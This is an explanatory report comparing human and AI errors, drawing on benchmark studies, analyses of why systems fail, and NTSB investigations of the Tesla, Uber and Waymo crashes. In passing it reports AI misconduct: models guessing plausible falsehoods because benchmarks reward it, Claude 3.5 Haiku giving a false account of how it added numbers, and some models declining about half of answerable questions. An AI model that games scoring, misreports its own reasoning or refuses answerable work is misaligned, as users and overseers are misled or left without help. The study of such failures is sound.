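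Words that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. But about 91% of players found "data", which 94% of the configurations missed, and 84% of players found "illicit", which 98% of the configurations missed.

Strong models do better than these figures suggest, because 30 of the 39 configurations used Qwen3 models, the largest of which found only 23% of the valid words. GPT-5-mini found 68% at its best. The players could also use hints, such as a table of the remaining words by first letter and length. Leaving "data" off a list is also an omission, which an operator might mind less than a false statement.

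Longer reasoning can cause an error on an easy question. Park and colleagues describe an exam question that 37.7% of students missed. The model GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered 4 when it replied briefly. With reasoning switched on, it wrote thousands of words of calculation and answered 4√13 or 16 in all five attempts. Such reversals were uncommon. Of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students missed, this model went from a right answer to a wrong one on four, and a Qwen model did so on 11. The Qwen figure comes partly from comparing two differently trained versions. When the version stayed the same, only three such questions remained.

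In one well-known question of this kind, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, and overlook that the car has to get there too. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 similar questions. In each, someone asks for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and includes irrelevant prices, times or distances. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not go on to produce a plan.

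None of the 12 models did well. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the questions and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, while eight models passed fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues kept a question only if a strong model failed it, and they rewrote the ones that models saw through. The models used for this screening included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the figures therefore do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use. They tested no people, so the study cannot show that people would do better.

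Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a blog post from a software company, reports that 10,000 people answered the original car wash question by choosing between walking and driving. Of these, 71.5% correctly chose to drive, so almost three in ten made the same mistake that had made the models look so strange. GPT-5 chose correctly at about the same rate, in seven of ten attempts. Opper also reports that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but with only ten attempts per model, a single answer can decide whether a model scores above or below the human figure.

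### Whether errors cluster and whether anything marks them

Several of these tests found clusters of AI errors, whereas Schneier and Sanders expect the errors to be spread evenly across topics. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 63.1% of the questions in which something breaks a rule, such as the one about the photographed banknotes, but only 30.3% of those in which a tool lacks a necessary property, such as the one about the slotted spoon. Across the 12 models, pass rates also fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose. In the Spelling Bee puzzles, people were 1.3 times as likely to find a four-letter word as one with seven or more letters. For models, this ratio ranged from 1.5 to more than 71.

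In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short written answers. He measured the models' agreement with human scorers using a form of kappa that penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Agreement was lower on reading questions than on science questions, even after he allowed for differences between the studies, models and training methods.

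Hardy also asked whether models have more trouble with questions on which human scorers disagree. He found no such link, and warns against assuming that models struggle where people do. The estimated effect was 0.00, but the 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.28, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. The evidence is also limited because all 890 results concern the same ten questions.

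AI errors therefore follow patterns, but these often depend on features that people would not think to check, such as the length of a word or the number of irrelevant figures in a request. Such errors look random to an operator who sorts cases by topic.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems' errors come without warning. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided a question they could not answer, while later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. In the car wash study, however, many failed answers contained a warning. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then produced a plan anyway on 44.0% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 did so on 21.7%. An operator who read the whole answer would have seen the objection. On another 32.4% of the questions, GPT-5.5 carried out the impossible request without any objection.

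### Models that fail on the same items

Models often fail on the same questions, so putting a doubtful answer's question to another model may not expose an error. In the car wash study, all 12 models failed on 207 of the 1,145 questions. If each had failed independently at its own overall rate, all 12 would have failed on only about 16.

Wu and colleagues measure the overlap between two models by dividing the number of questions that both fail by the number that at least one fails. The overlap ranges from 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-R1 to 0.85 for two versions of DeepSeek V4. These values seem high partly because the models failed often. The two DeepSeek V4 models failed 86% and 88% of the questions, so their overlap would have been about 0.77 even if their errors had been independent.

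Error consistency removes this effect. Calculated from the same figures, κ is about 0.40 for the two DeepSeek V4 models and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-R1. Checking a model's answers with a different developer's model would therefore probably catch more errors than checking them with another model from the same developer, though in this test neither would catch the errors on the 207 questions that every model got wrong. Wu and colleagues chose questions that strong models had already got wrong, so the overlap may be different on ordinary questions.

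Models also agreed with one another about which word puzzles were hard, with an average rank correlation of 0.46. This was slightly above the best agreement between any model and the human players, but Tuck and Verma caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because one concerns whole puzzles and the other single words.

### How quickly the results age

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard, released it in March 2026. People can solve every environment. The best AI score at release was 0.5%, which seemed to show clearly that the task was easy for people and almost impossible for AI.

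Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% by July, according to the foundation. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every developer. On the same day it scored 99.9% on a different harness, with OpenAI features designed to help the model manage long sessions. If an operator had learned in March that AI systems cannot handle unfamiliar games, that knowledge would have been badly out of date six months later. The gap between the two September scores also shows that a failure may come from the surrounding software as much as from the model.

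Some comparisons stop being useful because the models make too few errors. Gemini 3 Pro answered 99.4% of the 339 Korean exam questions correctly. It made only about two errors, which is too few to tell whether it tends to miss the questions people find hard. Researchers then need harder questions, but there may be few people to compare the models with on those.

A type of error can also persist in newer models after a test's scores are out of date. Zhou and colleagues found errors on easy questions in models up to GPT-4, and Park and colleagues found a few in much newer ones. An old test is therefore a safer guide to what kind of error an operator should look for than to how often it occurs, which needs to be measured again on the current version.

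### From test items to work

The participants in these comparisons are seldom people who supervise AI systems. They are students under time pressure, puzzle enthusiasts with hints, or members of the public answering a single question. A question that most 18-year-olds get wrong may be simple for an engineer, so a national error rate does not show what a particular operator would find hard. The vision studies compared individual people with each other as well as with models, but the exam studies report only totals for all students, which hide differences between them. Without knowing how well one student's errors predict another's, it is hard to tell whether a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 between people and models is low.

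Test items usually have one correct answer and contain everything needed to find it, but cases at work often don't. A test of separate questions also cannot show how errors build up when an AI agent works in steps.

These measures also count every error equally. Advice to walk to a car wash wastes a few minutes of the user's time, and the mistake is obvious once the user arrives. A missed bleed may kill the patient, and it may go unnoticed for days. Two systems with the same accuracy and the same κ can therefore differ greatly in the harm they do.

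Finally, a test measures people's errors before workplace procedures have prevented or caught some of them. Schneier and Sanders mention hospital staff who mark the correct limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards, and casinos that rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. At work, the relevant comparison is between the human and AI errors that get past the existing checks. Rotation doesn't help with a system that doesn't tire, and a second copy of the same model may repeat the first one's mistake when it checks the work.

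## How a system's design explains its failures

Same-task tests show which items an AI system gets wrong, but rarely show why. An operator who knows the cause of an error can better judge whether it will recur in new cases or survive an update. The cause may be the training data, the form in which the system receives its input, or what its developers rewarded during training. Researchers demonstrated several of these causes most clearly on older systems, but the design features behind them are often still in use.

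### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the system is meant to detect. Classifiers learn shortcuts because training only reduces the difference between their scores and the labels. In a medical image, a letter printed in the corner can reduce that difference as much as a sign of disease does, if both predict the label equally well.

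Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported AI systems that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined such systems with explanation tools. They found that the systems relied on features that accompanied the disease in the data but were not part of it, and that these systems failed in new hospitals. They attributed this to how developers had collected the images. Suppose all the positive images come from one hospital and all the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the hospitals, such as the lettering their machines print on an image, then separates the two groups perfectly. A classifier that learns the lettering will score highly on further images from the same two hospitals without learning anything about lungs.

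The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, points out that people take shortcuts too. But a radiologist would not think of diagnosing a lung from the lettering on the image, so an operator who imagines how a colleague might go wrong will not think of that error either.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing the system in another hospital is not enough, because a shortcut may work there as well. For example, doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so in any hospital an X-ray that shows a drain probably shows a collapsed lung that somebody has already found. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers performed worse on two large collections of X-rays when the images with drains were left out. A system that relies on drains is weakest on untreated patients, whom it could help most, and its overall accuracy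 does not show this.

These X-ray classifiers are old, but the training method still rewards any feature that predicts the label. The Geneva head-scan software may have falsely flagged calcium because it relied on brightness. Language models may also use shortcuts. Some models from 2026 still recommend walking to a nearby car wash, even though the car has to be there, possibly because a short distance is usually a good reason to walk. Nobody has traced either error to the training data, so a shortcut is only a plausible explanation for them.

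### Memorised moves and a short planning window

Some AI systems choose actions instead of labels. They follow a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Many learn their policy by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and a training program makes those that lead to a reward more likely.

In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues trained an agent in this way to play Amidar, a 1980s video game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid, scores points for each line segment it covers for the first time, and dies if it touches one of five enemies. The trained agent regularly finished all or most of the first level. It seemed to play cleverly, sometimes heading towards an enemy and turning away at the last moment.

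Druce and colleagues wanted to explain such moves in sentences like "it went west to avoid the enemy", but their software's explanations made no sense. They suspected that the problem lay with the agent, so they changed the game by removing some or all of the enemies, marking parts of the grid as already covered, or moving the player. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even though removing enemies makes the game easier for a person. They concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for the situations it had met in training and had learned no general rule.

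Every game of Amidar starts from the same position and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent can get a high score by memorising moves. By contrast, agents trained on 10,000 different levels of the game CoinRun succeeded on 80% to 90% of new levels, depending on the learning algorithm.

Druce and colleagues found another possible link between design and failure in MuZero, an algorithm that plans by predicting the results of its actions over a fixed number of steps. They set this window to 50 steps because longer predictions took too much computing power. MuZero had to balance a pole on a moving cart from starting positions that varied far more than those in training. It did better than two other algorithms at keeping the pole up for 50 steps or fewer. Over the full 500 steps it came second, while the other two succeeded in 92% and 82% of tests. This pattern suggests that the window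 limited MuZero's performance, but the researchers did not test this by changing the window. If the window is the cause, an agent trained with a 25-step window should lose its advantage sooner.

Narrow training can lead to this kind of memorisation, but not all AI systems have the problem. Current language models can solve many unfamiliar games, as the September scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. An operator supervising an agent trained for one factory or one stretch of road should still ask how much the developers varied the training conditions.

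### Text split into tokens

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number, so the model does not receive the text letter by letter. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3. Two other models did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

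Tokens make this harder, but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a text is the sum of its occurrences in the tokens:

count(text) = count(token 1) + count(token 2) + … + count(token *n*)

The tokens in "DEEPSEEK" contain 0, 2, 2 and 0 Es, so a model that had learned these counts could add them to get 4. Unlike a person, who can see the letters, the model depends on having learned which letters each token contains. Experiments are needed to measure how often this difference causes errors.

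*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that anyone can download. When the models answered directly, they gave the correct length of 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but only 46.2% of those split into six or more. When they could reason first, the figures were 100% and 75%. Longer words also take up more tokens, so length could partly explain this decline. The study therefore also used random strings of the same lengths as the words, which split into smaller tokens, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for English. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons between English and random text showed a clear difference, and the models found the random text easier in 23 of them. A person would probably find familiar words at least as easy as random strings. But most of the comparisons showed no clear difference, so token size explains only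 some of the errors.

Counting the items in a list is a different problem. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that models counted lists of random strings more accurately than the comparison lists, although each string used about four times as many tokens. An operator who has heard that "AI can't count because of tokens" would predict the opposite.

A model can work around tokenisation by spelling a word out, which makes each letter a separate token. According to Kalai and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did this with "DEEPSEEK" and correctly counted one D. But reasoning does not always help. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes less often with reasoning on (88.6%) than with it off (95.2%). The hardest task in SyntaxBench was to copy out the characters between two given positions in a long text, and the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time.

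These models are small, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so the figures do not apply to the largest commercial models. In still smaller and older models, the errors can be easy to overlook. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" when asked how often a letter occurs, whatever the word. An operator who tested only words containing the letter once would have seen mostly correct answers. An ordinary program is safer for any exact count.

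### The pull of likely text

In the first and longest stage of its training, a language model receives the beginning of a passage, usually from the internet, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Predicting each token from the ones before it is called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that, because of this training, models would make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

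In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not having been planned when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

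A person who can undo one of these shifts can undo the other, and their mistakes would probably leave some garbled words, whereas GPT-4's mistake was a fluent English sentence. Other errors followed the same pattern. The model counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30, a much more common number in text, when there were 29. It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but went wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

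OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, was among the first models with extensive training in reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested it on some of the same tasks. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. In some cases, it did worse on the rare version of a task only when the researchers made the problems harder. For example, it sorted ordinary lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did worse in reverse order when every word began with the letter *i*.

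Newer models have replaced GPT-4 and o1-preview, but they still learn to predict text before they learn to reason, so there is reason to expect a weaker version of the same tendency. In the study of list counting, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered "12" in 85% of cases when given 11 items. This hints at the same tendency, but the paper describes it as a preference for even numbers and does not test whether more common numbers are more often given as wrong answers. The cases likely to give operators trouble are those that closely resemble a familiar case but require a different answer, such as a standard contract with one unusual clause.

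### Training that rewards guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain hallucinations in two steps, one for each main stage of training.

The first step concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous. A model cannot work these out, so it has to have met them in the training text, preferably more than once. Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples that are the only one to answer their question. Let *m* be the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday, and let δ measure how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

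error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If 20% of the training examples are facts that appear only once (*s*), there are 100 million examples (*N*), and the model's calibration error (δ) is zero, the model will be wrong at least 18% of the time. This is because facts that appear only once indicate how many others the training text left out. If many birthdays appear once, many more probably never appear, and a model that imitates the text will supply dates for those people too.

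The bound applies to a model after the first stage of training, and only if the model is well calibrated. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, so later training could teach models to decline questions they cannot answer. According to the second step of the argument, it often fails to because developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

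Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model declines to answer the other 30, so it scores 70 and makes no errors. The other guesses, so on average it scores 77.5 with 22.5 wrong answers, and it ranks higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *q* then expects to score

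*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and the model that guesses falls to 55 while the other stays at 70.

The proof about scoring shows what a model that maximises its score would do, but not how much of the hallucination in real products comes from benchmarks. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Comparisons between existing models suggest that training partly determines how often a model declines to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had the same measured knowledge, with 38.8% of each model's answers matching the facts. But Gemma hallucinated 58.7% of the time, while Llama, which declined more often, hallucinated 30.0% of the time. Models can also decline too often, as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did when each declined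 about half of the questions.

Models from 2025 and 2026 still guess, and the pattern of their guesses fits the theory fairly well. *HalluHard* (2026) compared questions about obscure works of art and research papers with questions about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented than when it was real but obscure. An operator might expect the opposite, since a person who bluffs about an invented book seems less trustworthy than one who misremembers a rare one.

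The wording of a question also affects how often a model hallucinates. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six open models on terms and names that do not exist. The models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what these meant and in 16.2% when asked whether they existed. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3, so an operator can learn little about the model in use from a figure for language models in general.

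### Working out the cause of a failure

Failure analysis means working out why a system produced a wrong output and under what conditions it would do so again. An investigator can reproduce the error, use what is known of the design to list possible causes, change one factor at a time, test matched cases, and state the conditions under which the error should recur. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) took most of these steps with an Amidar agent in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, part of the same research effort that led to the work of Druce and colleagues.

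**Reproducing the error.** Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game Amidar in which they could change any detail. They ran the trained agent from its usual starting position, then again with one line segment already filled in. The second board was slightly closer to completion, yet the agent earned about a tenth of the reward. Amidar involves no chance, so the comparison gives the same result each time. A chatbot's answers often vary, so an investigator has to repeat the request several times, with the same version and settings, to learn how often the error occurs.

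The agent saw only the pixels of the last four frames, always started from the same place and earned reward only when the score rose. These facts suggest several possible causes, each of which would have different effects.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The changed board is harder | An agent trained on that board also scores low |
| The agent memorised moves from its usual start | More varied starts in training improve its play on changed boards |
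| The agent had too little training | Longer training improves its play on changed boards |
| The network is so large that it can store moves instead of learning rules | A smaller network does better on changed boards |

The researchers made only one kind of change in each test, so they could tell which kind caused the fall in reward. They removed enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments, or moved the player's starting point. Filling segments and moving the player reduced the reward most. In both cases the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without covering any segments.

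A low score on a changed board could mean that the board is difficult, so Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of board. These agents earned 77% of the normal reward on boards with filled segments and 90% on boards with a moved start, so both kinds were playable. On boards with enemies removed, the specially trained agent earned only 14%. The original agent's results on those boards are therefore poor evidence of memorisation, even though they look like the most striking failure to a human player.

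Tests of the other predictions mostly support memorisation as the best explanation, though the size of the network may have contributed. Starting training games with 50 random moves almost doubled the agent's reward on changed boards, while longer training made its play there slightly worse. Some smaller networks did better, but varying the starts had the largest effect.

An agent trained from one fixed start will probably fail if the game begins with segments filled in or with the player somewhere else, and retraining will not fix this unless the starts vary. This prediction is more useful to an operator than "the agent is unreliable", which is also true but doesn't help anyone decide when to check. The evidence comes from one game and one family of learning algorithms, so the prediction is a hypothesis for any other agent.

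Operators can rarely retrain a system, but they can often change its input to test an explanation for a failure. If a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, the operator can put spaces between the letters and ask again. This changes the tokens but not the letters, so a correct answer would support the explanation that the tokens caused the error. If the operator suspects that the model is following a familiar pattern, they can ask a similar question for which the common answer is correct and compare the two responses.

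### Looking inside the model

All of these tests examine only the system's behaviour, whereas interpretability research examines the calculations inside it. Witty and colleagues did a little of this when they compared activity in the last layer of the agent's network during training and during the tests. The agent did worst on the boards that produced activity furthest from anything in training. This supports the finding from the game scores, and such a comparison could in principle warn an operator that the agent is facing an unfamiliar situation. The agent's own forecast of its reward gave no such warning, because it was roughly right on the usual board but too high on the changed ones.

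In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers such as 36 and 59. They found that the model estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit in parallel, then combines the two results to get 95. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

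The model's answer was correct, but its explanation of how it got the answer was wrong. This is probably because the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by whatever calculation gave the right next token. The explanation a model gives afterwards is also generated text, and when it sounds like a person's reasoning, it encourages people to assume that the model reasoned as a person would.

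An operator can still use such an account as a hypothesis if it predicts something. Someone who adds 36 and 59 but forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model that gets the last digit right but estimates the size of the sum poorly could answer either 85 or 105. If it sometimes answered 105, the operator would have evidence against the schoolbook account without looking inside the model.

The text a reasoning model writes before it answers is more credible, because the model uses it as input for the answer. When DeepSeek-R1 spells out a word, for example, the written letters help it count. Even so, the answer may not follow from the reasoning. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on questions with penalties for wrong answers and found that DeepSeek's reasoning model often expressed doubt but rarely then declined to answer. The addition example comes from a single model released in 2024,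 so it shows that a self-description can be false, but not how often newer models' self-descriptions are. A model's explanations should not count as evidence of why it made an error until an operator has tested them against its behaviour.

### What explanation tools can miss

A saliency map is a common tool for explaining systems that process images. It colours the parts of the picture that most influence the output, which are usually found by blurring or masking small areas and measuring how the output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that other researchers had made about game-playing agents based on such maps. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support.

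Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Researchers had long believed that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, and the map highlighted the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel elsewhere on the screen, the map did not reliably highlight it. The agent seemed to respond to the original region of the screen, whatever was there.

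Atrey and colleagues also trained an Amidar agent with a different learning algorithm, and its map highlighted the score displayed on the screen. A person might glance at the score but would not use it to choose moves. When the researchers changed only the displayed number, the agent played worse, by an amount that depended on the change, so the display did affect its moves. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly, and an operator who relied on them would not have noticed the difference.

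Masking pixels can also answer a different question from the one the operator asked. Druce and colleagues imagine a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian, and an operator who wants to know whether it would have detected the same person in brighter clothes. The software can only report what happens when certain pixels change, and a patch of altered pixels may not look like brighter clothes or anything else that occurs on a street. The system's response to the patch may therefore be a poor guide to how it responds to real pedestrians. Witty and Atrey avoided this problem by changing the game itself and letting it draw the new screen.

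Many different changes could have reversed a decision, so even when "what if" explanations are accurate, someone or something must choose which to give. Druce and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy. Some flowers died because nobody watered them, and they would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. People blame the gardener, but software has no simple rule for excluding the Queen. The team later showed explanations to StarCraft players and found that the players' own ideas of how the AI worked were hard to change.

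The most serious limit of explanation tools is that they can miss shortcuts nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on planted shortcuts. The tools they tested were ineffective when the user did not know which shortcut to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some tools also pointed to a shortcut in models that did not use one.

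DeGrave and colleagues found shortcuts with explanation tools, but they also knew how developers had put the X-ray collections together, so they had reason to suspect that differences between hospitals were a source of shortcuts. An operator who knows where a system's training data came from can likewise list possible shortcuts and test each one. A map that shows no obvious shortcut is much less reassuring when the system's training data is secret.

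## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators can often see an AI system's training data and the records it keeps while running, which operators rarely can, and they can ask the developers how they designed it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable causes of transport accidents and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. It cannot enforce its recommendations, though companies typically adopt them, as Lung and Carlson note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). Its reports on two fatal crashes show that a car's log can mislead anyone who does not know what the designers built the system to do.

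### A truck across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but the driver still had to watch the road. A truck coming the other way turned left across the car's path. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died.

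According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the driver's last input came 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the set speed. After that, the car's log shows no braking and no change in steering. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both on, but neither reacted. The log contains no evidence that any of the systems detected the truck.

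The warning and braking systems failed to respond because Tesla had built them to recognise vehicles travelling ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing from the side. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reproduced the failure on a test track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions there, but neither it nor a Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. None of the manufacturers NHTSA contacted had designed the emergency braking in their cars up to the 2016 model year for such collisions. The regulator concluded that the car had no defect.

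The side of a trailer is one of the easiest obstacles on a road for a person to see. NTSB calculated that the two drivers could see each other from 345 metres away, which gave them up to 10.4 seconds at the Tesla's speed. It concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash. Autopilot had detected a vehicle ahead seven times on that trip. A driver who had watched it follow cars could easily assume that it would also detect something much larger, which would be human projection.

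The NTSB inferred from the way the driver used Autopilot that he relied on it too much and did not understand its limits. It was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. He also used it on roads Tesla had not intended it for. But the car's log doesn't show whether he was unaware of the limits or knew them and took the risk, and investigators could not establish why he was inattentive.

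According to the owner's manual, the steering function was for highways with entry and exit ramps. The crash happened on a straight, divided four-lane highway with side roads joining it directly. A driver who knew only the rule might consider such a road close enough. If the driver also knew that the system could not detect crossing traffic, they would understand why the ramps mattered and watch the junctions.

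### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's classifications and predictions from the moment it first detected her.

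| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
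| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

The way the software predicted paths kept it from recognising the pedestrian as a hazard until it had tracked her for more than four seconds. It did not need to identify her as a pedestrian, because anything moving into the car's lane is a hazard. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects of that class, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the classification changed. With a single position it could not calculate a speed or direction, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough, the software expected her to travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. Uber had also not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could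 assign to a pedestrian.

A person who can't tell whether a dim shape is a cyclist or a pedestrian can still see that it is moving from left to right. If they change their mind about what it is, they still remember where it was.

Uber later changed the software to keep the earlier positions and to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, a newer version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version both recognised her correctly and predicted her path better, so the simulation does not show how much discarding the earlier positions contributed to the crash.

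The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

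The limit on how quickly braking could build up may have mattered more than the delay. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph without the delay, even if the software had been allowed to brake when a crash was unavoidable. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted afterwards, 20 m/s² per second, the speed would have been 20 to 25 mph.

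Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in the simulations that the sensors worked perfectly.

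NTSB also calculated that an attentive driver would have had the woman in their normal field of view from 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped before reaching her by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The operator had a television programme playing on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

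The NTSB found that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and had since driven the route 73 times with the software in control. A legal duty to train operators would therefore not have been enough to prevent this crash. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so those 73 trips may have made her less watchful. More detailed knowledge of the software would have helped her little, because she only needed to see a woman crossing the road to stop the car.

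### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator in the car, but the software can request information or advice from a person elsewhere, known as remote assistance. In September 2025, one of these cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records the investigation that followed. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 more cases. In one, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, as NPR reported in *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

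*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation from its recall filing. The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car could stop correctly for a bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and pass it illegally to clear the road. A person who saw this would probably think instead that the car had not noticed the bus or was impatient.

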